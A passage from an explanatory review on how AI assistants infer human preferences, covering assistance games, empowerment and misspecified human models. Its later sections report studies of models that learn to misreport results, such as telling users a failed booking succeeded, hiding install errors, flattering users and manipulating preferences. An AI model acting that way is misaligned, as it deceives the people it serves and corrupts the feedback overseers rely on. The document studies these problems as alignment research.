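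| Model of a person building alone | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by AlphaZero to maximise reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising model built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. The imitating model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind real players. The combined model searches for moves that earn points while staying close to what people usually do. Its predictions were almost as good as the imitating model's, and it worked at close to human speed.

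These differences carried over to the assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each human model, then paired it with all the other human models. The assistants trained with reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with combined models generally did best. The team used one of the assistants trained with a combined model in the study with real players.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) has the system infer a person's biases along with their reward function, rather than fixing one set of biases in advance. The system still needs a model of the biases people might have, and an error in that model can lead it to the wrong goal.

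### A guarantee for repeated games

Good results in Minecraft don't guarantee that a person and an assistant will learn to work together on a new task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a simpler game that the two play repeatedly. In each round the person sees their current preference θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward.

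The players begin without an agreed meaning for any action. If Deniz marks a paragraph in yellow, the assistant has to learn whether to shorten it or check its figures. The yardstick is the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have chosen with full knowledge of all the preferences in advance. The algorithms guarantee:

Total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) × reward of the best fixed pair − a learning loss

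Here 1 − 1/e is about 63%. Over T rounds, the learning loss grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Playing 16 times as many rounds roughly halves this average. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes of policy, the total loss grows only in proportion to the square root of T, and playing four times as many rounds halves the average.

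The number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially with the size of the game, so an algorithm can't compare them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the problem by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists its response to each action the person could take. The person picks whichever combination of action and response suits their current preference. Adding an item never makes the menu worse, but it helps less when the menu already contains good alternatives. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient algorithms can find good solutions to problems that have it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

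The person rarely changes plans and the assistant adapts quickly, which makes learning possible. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of the person's actions and learns which response to that action has recently earned the most reward.

These assumptions are hard to meet in an office. The person, like the assistant, must follow a prescribed algorithm that involves repeatedly calculating a good joint plan. The assistant must see the true reward after every round, but Deniz may never tell it how useful its last edit was. Preferences can change from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. This excludes constructed preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what a system can learn when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

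### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant can sometimes help without working out what the person wants. For example, if it moves a box that blocks one of two paths, the person can take either one. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed training assistants to increase people's empowerment, meaning their ability to control what happens around them.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version of this for more complex environments. It measures how much the person's current action reveals about the future:

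Empowerment now = average of log [ P(future state given the person's action) / P(future state) ]

Suppose Deniz is equally likely to open either of two files, and each leads to a different version of the report. His choice then carries one bit of information about the future. If he is locked out of both files, his click carries no information because it changes nothing. An assistant can restore the bit by unlocking both files, without knowing which one he wants.

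The method trains a neural network to estimate this quantity from experience and rewards the assistant for increasing it, both now and at later steps. The paper tests it in Overcooked with a simulated player who imitates people:

| Kitchen layout | Empowerment method | Inferring the reward function | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
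| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowerment method scored highest in all three kitchens. But this was a poor test of what good goal inference could achieve, because the method that inferred a reward function did only slightly better than random moves in Asymmetric Advantages, no better in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room. The experiments also included no real people.

The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the person a certain level of reward on average. The proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states of the world. Real goals are much more concentrated. Deniz, for example, cares about a few versions of the report and has no use for control over the millions of others.

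The main weakness of maximising empowerment is that people often want to give up options. In the paper's example, a couple who decide to have a child can then choose from far fewer holidays. An assistant that only maximised empowerment might discourage them from having the child. It might also keep Deniz's report in draft forever, because sending it to the client would end his ability to change it. In a team, increasing one person's control can reduce another's, so somebody would still have to decide whom the assistant should empower.

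## Do people want the partner that performs best?

Ruth might accept a slightly worse report if she could write the summary herself. She has preferences about the report, such as its length and accuracy, and separate preferences about how she and the assistant work together, such as who leads, who does which part, and how predictable the assistant is. An assistant could therefore learn exactly what report she wants, and she might still prefer not to work with it.

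*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent could do for them. In their written answers, people were often happy for the agent to do much of a task if they stayed involved or kept the final say. People who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. The tasks were imagined, but people in experiments have also preferred partners that didn't get the best results.

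### Rating a teammate in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to stack cards in the right order. They can't see their own cards and can communicate only through a small set of hints. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 241 people played four games with one AI agent and four with another. Players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a reason to care about performance.

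Players rated each agent on six statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities. The researchers added up the answers and correlated the totals with the agents' traits, most of which they had measured in games between AI agents. One of the eight agents moved at random, which distorts several of the correlations.

| Trait | Correlation with rating, all agents | Without the random agent |
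|---|---|---|
| How closely its moves and its partner's moves are related | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Variety of its moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Score with the human player | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

With a correlation of 0.20, the score a person achieved with an agent accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The two agents that played best with unfamiliar AI partners received low ratings, although developers have also assumed that people will like such agents. Similarly, agents that did well with their own copies in Overcooked coordinated poorly with people.

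Visible blunders seem to matter a great deal to people. Players could press a button to flag a questionable move. Of the flags for playing a card, 43% were for cards already known to be unplayable, although agents rarely made this mistake. A move that serves a good long-term plan can also look like a blunder. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to the person beforehand.

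The study's evidence that scores predict ratings poorly is stronger than its evidence that any other trait predicts them well. Excluding the random agent, it compared only seven agents, and three of them came from the same training method, which discourages private conventions between partners. These three had the most varied moves and also received some of the highest ratings, so anything else they had in common could explain why people liked them. The study also can't show whether people prefer predictable agents, because predictability was part of the rating.

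### Agents that leave room for the person

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an agent's behaviour more directly. In their game, a person and an agent each steer a marker to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points, and try to maximise their combined score. The 287 people in the analysis played with two agents at a time and chose the one they preferred, once with few targets on the screen and once with many. All five agents used the same planning algorithm.

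| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes no account of the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays out of the person's half | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for low-value targets first | 67% | 44% |

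People strongly disliked the Ignorant agent, and their own scores were lowest with it. With few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent had the highest combined score, but teams with the more considerate Omit agent came close. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than the Ignorant agent's teams, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

Mayer and colleagues used the noisy choice model to work out what drove these choices. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect by itself. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and falling behind the agent bothered them more than being ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets the person was pursuing. However, participants received a flat $5, so choosing a weaker partner didn't reduce their pay.

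### When keeping control is expensive

In a bargaining game, by contrast, people's wish for control reduced what their groups earned. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip had a different value for each player, and every trade needed another player to accept it. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI system. An Advisor suggested offers, a Coach commented on offers the person had drafted, and a Delegate made offers on the person's behalf. Players could also act without the help.

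The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of players and the Delegate of 19%, but groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI's offers were better than people's own in all three conditions, but people often changed or ignored them when using the Advisor or the Coach. When one player used the Delegate, surplus rose by 21.6% for players who weren't using the AI, because they received better offers.

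This is a real cost of keeping control, but the game's design made one likely to appear. The researchers assigned the value of every chip, so the AI had no hidden preferences to misjudge. The earnings also don't include any value people place on making their own decisions.

### Learning how someone wants to share the work

An assistant that knows nothing about how a person likes to work may divide tasks by efficiency alone. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested four models in a maze where either the model or a person could reach the exit. The four human players were also authors of the paper. Three of the models could solve the maze reliably. They gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person was closer to the exit, and otherwise almost always took it themselves. None of the four models ever gave the person the first move without recommending a direction,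 which was reasonable because the model could see the whole maze and the person only part of it. But a model that divides work by efficiency alone would give Ruth the summary only if she were the faster writer.

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, treat the division of work as something a robot can learn. In their example, a person unloading a dishwasher doesn't trust the robot with glasses but is happy for it to handle the cutlery. The team's reward has three parts:

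Total reward = reward for the task + person's reward for their own actions + robot's reward for its own actions

The robot's part of the reward reflects what it can do safely. Only the person knows their part, so the robot has to infer it from their actions. An ordinary assistance game could include these preferences in its single reward function, but keeping them separate lets the robot distinguish what the person enjoys doing from what the task requires.

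People's preferences are hard to infer from their actions because those actions already depend on the robot's. Suppose a report needs a summary and a set of charts, and the assistant always starts on the summary. Paul makes the charts five times in a row. If the assistant treats these as free choices under the noisy choice model, with β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, its confidence that he prefers charts will rise from 50% to over 99%. But Paul may have made the charts only because nothing else was left, in which case his behaviour is not evidence of his preference.

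In Zhao and colleagues' method, the robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot will respond in the best possible way. One version also favours actions that leave the person with an informative choice next. Here, the assistant could leave both parts open and see which one Paul takes.

In simulations, each method did best with people who behaved as it assumed. Seeking informative choices didn't significantly improve the results and made them worse at first. A pilot with five real people was too small to establish a difference between methods. In it, teams using the version that sought informative choices achieved 86% of the best possible reward by the final round, compared with 72% for the version that didn't and 48% and 62% for two other methods.

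This method learns what people want to do themselves, but they may also care how their partner does its part. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023) uses comparisons to learn both. The person watches two clips of the whole team at work and chooses the better one. In one test, a simulated driver wants the AI's car to overtake in a particular lane.

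To make a clip, however, the system has to fill in the person's actions as well as its own. The method worked well only when the simulated person had a single plan and the system had access to their actions throughout training. When the system had to fill in random actions instead, performance collapsed. Random actions are a very poor guess, and the researchers suggest that a model of the person might do better. Performance also fell when the person switched between three acceptable plans, because the system had to learn one way of working that suited all three.

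Even a correct answer about which role a person prefers may become outdated. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studied a version of chess in which a person and an AI system split each decision. It notes that people's preferred role can shift during a task as their trust changes or the decisions get harder, and that their behaviour can help signal this. For example, Paul may want to write the first summary himself but have the AI system write the tenth.

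### When a different ranking helps

An assistant that ranks options exactly as a person does can also be less useful than one that ranks them differently. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an assistant that makes a shortlist for the person to choose from.

Suppose Ruth needs one of three charts. Chart A is worth 10 to her, C is worth 0, and B is worth something in between. She doesn't always recognise the best chart, so the ranking in her head when she chooses may contain errors. Assume that it follows the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, with each pair in the wrong order making a ranking nine times less likely:

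P(ranking) ∝ (1/9)^(number of pairs in the wrong order)

Ruth then wrongly picks B over A 10% of the time, but wrongly picks C over A only about 2% of the time. The assistant always shows her the two charts it ranks highest. If it shares her ranking, it shows A and B, and her choice is worth an average of 9 + 0.1 × the value of B. If it wrongly ranks C above B, it shows A and C, and her choice is worth an average of about 9.8.

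| Value of B | Ruth chooses alone | Same ranking (shows A and B) | C ranked above B (shows A and C) | A ranked last (shows B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 9.0 | **9.8** | 0 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 9.5 | **9.8** | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9.8 | **9.9** | 9.8 | 8.1 |

The assistant that disagrees with Ruth about B and C is better for her when B is worth less than about 8, because it removes the chart she is most likely to choose by mistake. When B is nearly as good as A, that mistake does her little harm, and she does better with an assistant that shares her ranking. Song and colleagues prove more generally that swapping two options in the assistant's ranking helps the person if both are among the least valuable to them, and hurts them if one is their favourite.

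The result assumes that Ruth has a settled ranking despite her errors, that the order in which she sees the charts doesn't affect her, and that the assistant just shows its own favourites. An assistant that understood Ruth's errors as well as her tastes would show her A and C on purpose. Designers should therefore aim to leave out near misses that people might choose by mistake. Giving the assistant different preferences is a risky way to do this, since it may disagree with Ruth about A instead.

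A shared assistant may have to make one shortlist for several people. If each of them values only their own favourite, a list of everyone's favourites makes them all better off than choosing alone, as long as the list leaves out at least one option.

### Agreeing where people are confident

If an assistant disagrees with people too often, they may stop listening to it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model this by assuming that people ignore advice when they feel confident. When they don't, they follow it with a probability that depends on how often the assistant has agreed with them before:

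Chance of following advice = 1 − share of confident cases in which the assistant disagrees

Suppose Deniz is right about half of the figures he is unsure of, and the assistant is right about 80% of them. If the assistant has contradicted him on 30% of the figures he was confident about, he follows its advice 70% of the time when he is unsure. His accuracy on the figures he is unsure of is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%. If the assistant had always agreed with him when he was confident, he would always follow its advice when unsure, and his accuracy on those figures would be 80%.

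Amin and colleagues propose training two models. One imitates people's judgements in cases where people tend to be confident, and the other is trained for accuracy in the remaining cases. The system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident in its own answer. The researchers tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

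| Assistant | Its accuracy alone | Accuracy of person and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementing model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

This test simulated human decisions from real people's accuracy and confidence, using the same rule about trust that the method assumes. The switching system was also far more accurate than the ordinary model on its own, so some of the improvement may come from better advice rather than greater trust. The switching system would have done better without the simulated person.

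The proposal also has an ethical problem. If Deniz is confident about a wrong figure, the agreeing model is trained to repeat his error. In the paper's model, this is harmless because he would have ignored a warning anyway, but in practice he might have checked the figure. He would also come to trust the assistant partly because it imitates him, which is close to flattery. An assistant can avoid needless disagreement about wording and layout, but it should still tell him when a figure seems wrong.

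### Who should decide

When people like one assistant better but get better results with another, a designer should first look for a version that offers both. The Omit agent came close by following a simple rule against taking the person's targets. If a conflict remains, the designer shouldn't automatically favor either satisfaction or performance. Satisfaction ratings can reward an assistant for repeating people's mistakes, and performance scores ignore the value people find in doing the work.

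Suppose writing the summary himself is worth 2 to Paul, and the improvement to the report from letting the assistant write it is worth 1 to him. If nobody else is affected, he should write it. To choose well, he needs to know how much worse the report would be if he did, so the assistant should offer him a comparison or an honest estimate.

Other people are often affected, as they were in the bargaining game. If Paul's summary might mislead the client, his enjoyment isn't enough to decide the matter, and the person responsible for the report should decide after hearing from him. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) gives accountability and people's sense of control over their own actions as reasons for keeping a person in the lead. The paper describes leading as setting goals, making the important decisions and stepping in when something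 goes wrong, so the leader doesn't have to approve every small step.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the assistant acts on its own but people have a short time to veto each action. They haven't tested it, and it would suit only work that is easy to undo, such as reformatting a table. The team should also be able to change the arrangement partway through, since Paul may get tired of summaries.

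## Why do systems learn preferences that people do not have?

Ruth has visited a client in another city five times and taken the train every time. She would rather fly, but the company's booking tool hides flights on that route. The shared assistant has no information about this, so it treats each trip as a choice between the train and a flight. Under the noisy choice model, with β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, after five trips it assigns a 99.3% probability to her preferring the train. Paul's charts could mislead it in the same way when he had nothing else left to do.

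More data makes the error worse. After ten trips, the assistant assigns a 99.995% probability to her preferring the train. If it had accounted for the booking tool, it would have predicted that she would take the train whatever she preferred, and the probability would have stayed at 50%.

### A wrong model of the person

The assistant was wrong about Ruth's choice set, the options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger pack will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and wants to pay more for fewer peanuts.

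Researchers used simulations to measure how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which routes a person considered. On four maps with patches of lava, a simulated person showed the robot the best route among those the person had in mind, and the robot inferred a reward function from it. The researchers compared the reward the robot earned with what it would have earned by learning from the correct set of routes. Reaching the goal was worth a reward of 2.

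| Routes the robot assumes | Had the person considered the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the error helped. The median loss was zero in every row, but one case in the last row had a loss of 24.7. The worst errors occur when the person chooses the worst of the routes the robot thinks were available. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants, in this case a long walk through lava. Ruth also took the worse of the two options that the assistant imagines.

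Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which worked well when the person had considered the best route. This would not help Ruth, because the assistant went wrong by assuming an option she didn't have. They also suggest checking the options with the person, which would help her. She could answer "Could you have flown?" in a second, and if the assistant can open the booking tool itself, it might not need to ask.

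A system can also be wrong about how people choose. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a much larger one further off. A robot that assumes noisy choice, meaning that people usually pick the better option but make random mistakes, concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy choice hurt inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did. A system can learn a lot from a biased person if it knows the bias.

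No human model will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a small error can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error can lead to a badly wrong reward function if it affects exactly the actions that the system observes. They consider such a coincidence unlikely. Under an extra condition, they also prove a limit on the average error:

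Average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions

The constant c is larger when behaviour gives clearer evidence about rewards. The condition roughly requires that, as one option's reward rises, people who turn away from another option don't come back to it. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems where this condition fails.

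The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers replaced a model of near-perfect play with one that imitated these players.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers two reward functions assign, which can be tiny even when the functions rank everything in opposite orders. For example, one function could give trains 0.01 and flights 0, and the other the reverse. Skalse and Abate compare rankings instead, and prove that if a system is even slightly wrong about how much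 people discount later rewards, or about what their actions lead to, it can infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

Systems can learn preferences that people do not have because very different reward functions can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a system assumes that people value a reward one step away at 90% of what it would be worth now. A bonus of 900 now and a penalty of 1,000 at the next step then cancel, so the system could add both to its reward function without changing its predictions. If the true figure is 91%, the two leave a net loss of 10, which would outweigh a real preference worth 1.

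A wrong value of β can make an assistant confident too soon, but with unlimited data it doesn't change the ranking.

The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues study cases with a few unknown parameters. An assistant learning about trains and flights is closer to the second case, so a better human model will probably help it. It should still test what it has learned on new choices before relying on it.

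### Raters who see only part of the work

People who rate an assistant may not know what it did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. The users tended to give poor ratings if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

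*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar case. An assistant is asked to install software, and the rater sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can let the error appear in the log or suppress it. Suppose that not trying is worth 0 to the rater, a failure she sees is worth −4, and a failure she doesn't see is worth −8 because she will discover it later at a worse moment.

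A rater who sees no message has to guess what happened. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, she values a log with no message at 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.6. Hiding a failure therefore gets a better rating than showing it, even though hiding it is worse for her. Hiding gets a worse rating only when she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%.

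If Deniz is instead too suspicious and assumes that a silent assistant has done nothing, the assistant can earn better ratings by sending him long progress reports that he doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They use the term "deceptive inflation" for making results look better than they are. They prove that if standard RLHF under these conditions settles on behaviour that isn't the best for the rater, that behaviour must involve overjustification, deceptive inflation or both.

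The researchers tried to fix this by modelling what the rater could see and what she would conclude from it. In three of four small simulations, the system then found the best behaviour where standard RLHF had not. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings fitted several reward functions and the system happened to pick a good one. In the fourth simulation, the system still hid errors. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, which is hard to find out in a real office.

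A more practical remedy is to let people judge the assistant's reply by its consequences, which *RLHS* (2025) simulates and shows to raters. Someone who reads that their flight is booked will be pleased, but not if they also see that they will be turned away at the airport. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this method left users significantly better off than training on immediate ratings, and they remained highly satisfied. The method relies on accurate simulations, which are harder to produce as the consequences grow more complex.

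Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people will approve of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment that rewarded a model only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but approval from human evaluators rose only slightly or fell, partly because its explanations were unconvincing.

### Feedback that rewards pleasing people

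Even a rater who sees everything may prefer a sycophantic reply, one that agrees with them or praises them more than the facts justify. If Ruth rates assistants higher when they praise her drafts, a system can learn that she wants praise, even though she actually wants to find the mistakes.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Test users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.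 It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so this case can't show how much the ratings contributed. Williams and colleagues tested their effect more directly by training a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

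Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling. All the users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

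How much do real people reward agreement? Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at three sets of human ratings:

| Ratings | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
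| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was modest, and often strongest when the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral claims, the more agreeable reply won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost more often than it won, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' general preference for agreement is too weak to be a simple explanation of sycophancy. However, they didn't train models on these ratings, and a small average bias could still matter, since Williams and colleagues found that models learned to give harmful replies even when only 2% of users rewarded them.

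Remembering things about someone can also make an assistant more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited unjustified agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. Without the description, the models agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. The description raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, but an assistant that keeps notes on its team may have the same problem. Remembering that Deniz distrusts a supplier may help it write to him, but could also make it too quick to agree that the supplier's figures are wrong.

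*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and another to agree even when that made it less accurate. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions, three of which appear here.

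| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect (out of 5) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | – | 4.41 |
| Told to agree | 8.7% | 4.47 | – |

People rated the accurate version significantly lower than the other two for both respect and satisfaction. Telling the model to be more agreeable than usual didn't raise its ratings significantly. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions.

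Naveed and Fain caution that this doesn't mean people prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, and people may have rated the accurate version lower because of its tone. An assistant that disagreed more tactfully might do better on both.

Sycophancy could be especially harmful when colleagues disagree. In experiments on personal conflicts, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps because the model mentioned the other person's perspective less often. So if Deniz complains to the shared assistant about Ruth, his rating of its reply will be a poor guide to whether the reply helped.

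The best protection is to measure accuracy and outcomes separately from approval, and to give them priority when they conflict with it. OpenAI now says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. For the same reason, Ruth could ask for comments on a draft without saying she wrote it. In Naveed and Fain's tests, adding "I wrote" made the ordinary version's feedback more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons where the two sets of comments differed in tone.

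### Clicks that people regret

People also do things they don't endorse. Suppose the assistant sends Paul two links every morning, one to industry gossip and one to changes in a client's contract. He opens the gossip first on 80% of mornings. With β = 1, the noisy choice model assigns the gossip a utility about 1.4 higher than that of the contract news.

But a tempting headline may add to a link's appeal only at the moment of clicking. If it adds 2.4, the same clicks are consistent with a person who, on reflection, values the contract news more by 1. Clicks depend only on the total of preference and momentary impulse, so collecting more of them won't show how much each contributes.

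The economists and computer scientists Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan describe users of online platforms as having an impulsive side and a deliberate side that can want different things. In their model, a platform can increase the time people spend on it while making them worse off. Smitha Milli and colleagues found some evidence of this conflict on Twitter. Compared with a chronological feed, the site's engagement-based ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

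An assistant can ask Paul in the evening which link was worth his time, or let him choose next week's topics in advance, when no headline is tempting him. His answers will also contain errors, as the earlier studies of stated preferences found. Asking about particular items is probably safer than asking what he values in general. Following stated preferences can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostility fell, but the ranking may also have reinforced echo chambers.

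### Preferences that change

All these remedies assume there is a settled preference to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences change, sometimes because of the AI system itself. In one example, Alice tells her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even if the assistant has learned exactly what she wanted at both times, that does not determine which request it should follow.

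Carroll and colleagues let the reward parameters θ change over time. The system's actions can affect θ as well as the state of the world, so a designer has to decide whose θ to use when adding up the rewards.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system maximises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ) | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the start | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀) | The person can't outgrow an early preference |
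| The person at the end | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ at the end) | Successful manipulation counts as success |
| Every version of the person | Only what they all approve of | There may be nothing left to do |

A second example shows how the first rule fails. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy under this rule is to convert him.

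Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him only if the system learned those preferences before he came to believe conspiracy theories. If it learned his preferences afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories permanently. Judging everything by his final preferences would not protect him, because by then he would approve of having been converted.

The rewards alone can't show that the influence was bad, because a teacher who turns a reluctant student into an enthusiastic one could produce the same rewards. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and concluded that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

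The same problem could arise in Ruth's team. An assistant trained to maximise Deniz's future satisfaction could check the figures every time, but it would take less work to reassure him until he stopped caring about them. If his preference was constructed, there isn't even an earlier preference to consult.

A system rewarded only for short-term results has less reason to invest in changing people, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence them. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose tastes change without a complete theory of whose preferences count. An assistant could do the same by recording when and why Deniz set a rule, and asking him before treating a later request as a change of mind. Alice could also decide, while she is calm, how long her rule should last and what it would take to cancel it.

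### Does staying uncertain help?

An assistant that always allows that it may be wrong about Ruth can keep asking questions and accept correction, but starting out uncertain does not ensure that it will stay uncertain. The assistant in the train example first gave "Ruth prefers flying" a probability of 50%, then lowered it to 0.7% after observing her trips. The robots in Freedman and colleagues' experiments also began with the true reward function among the possibilities, and some still inferred the opposite.

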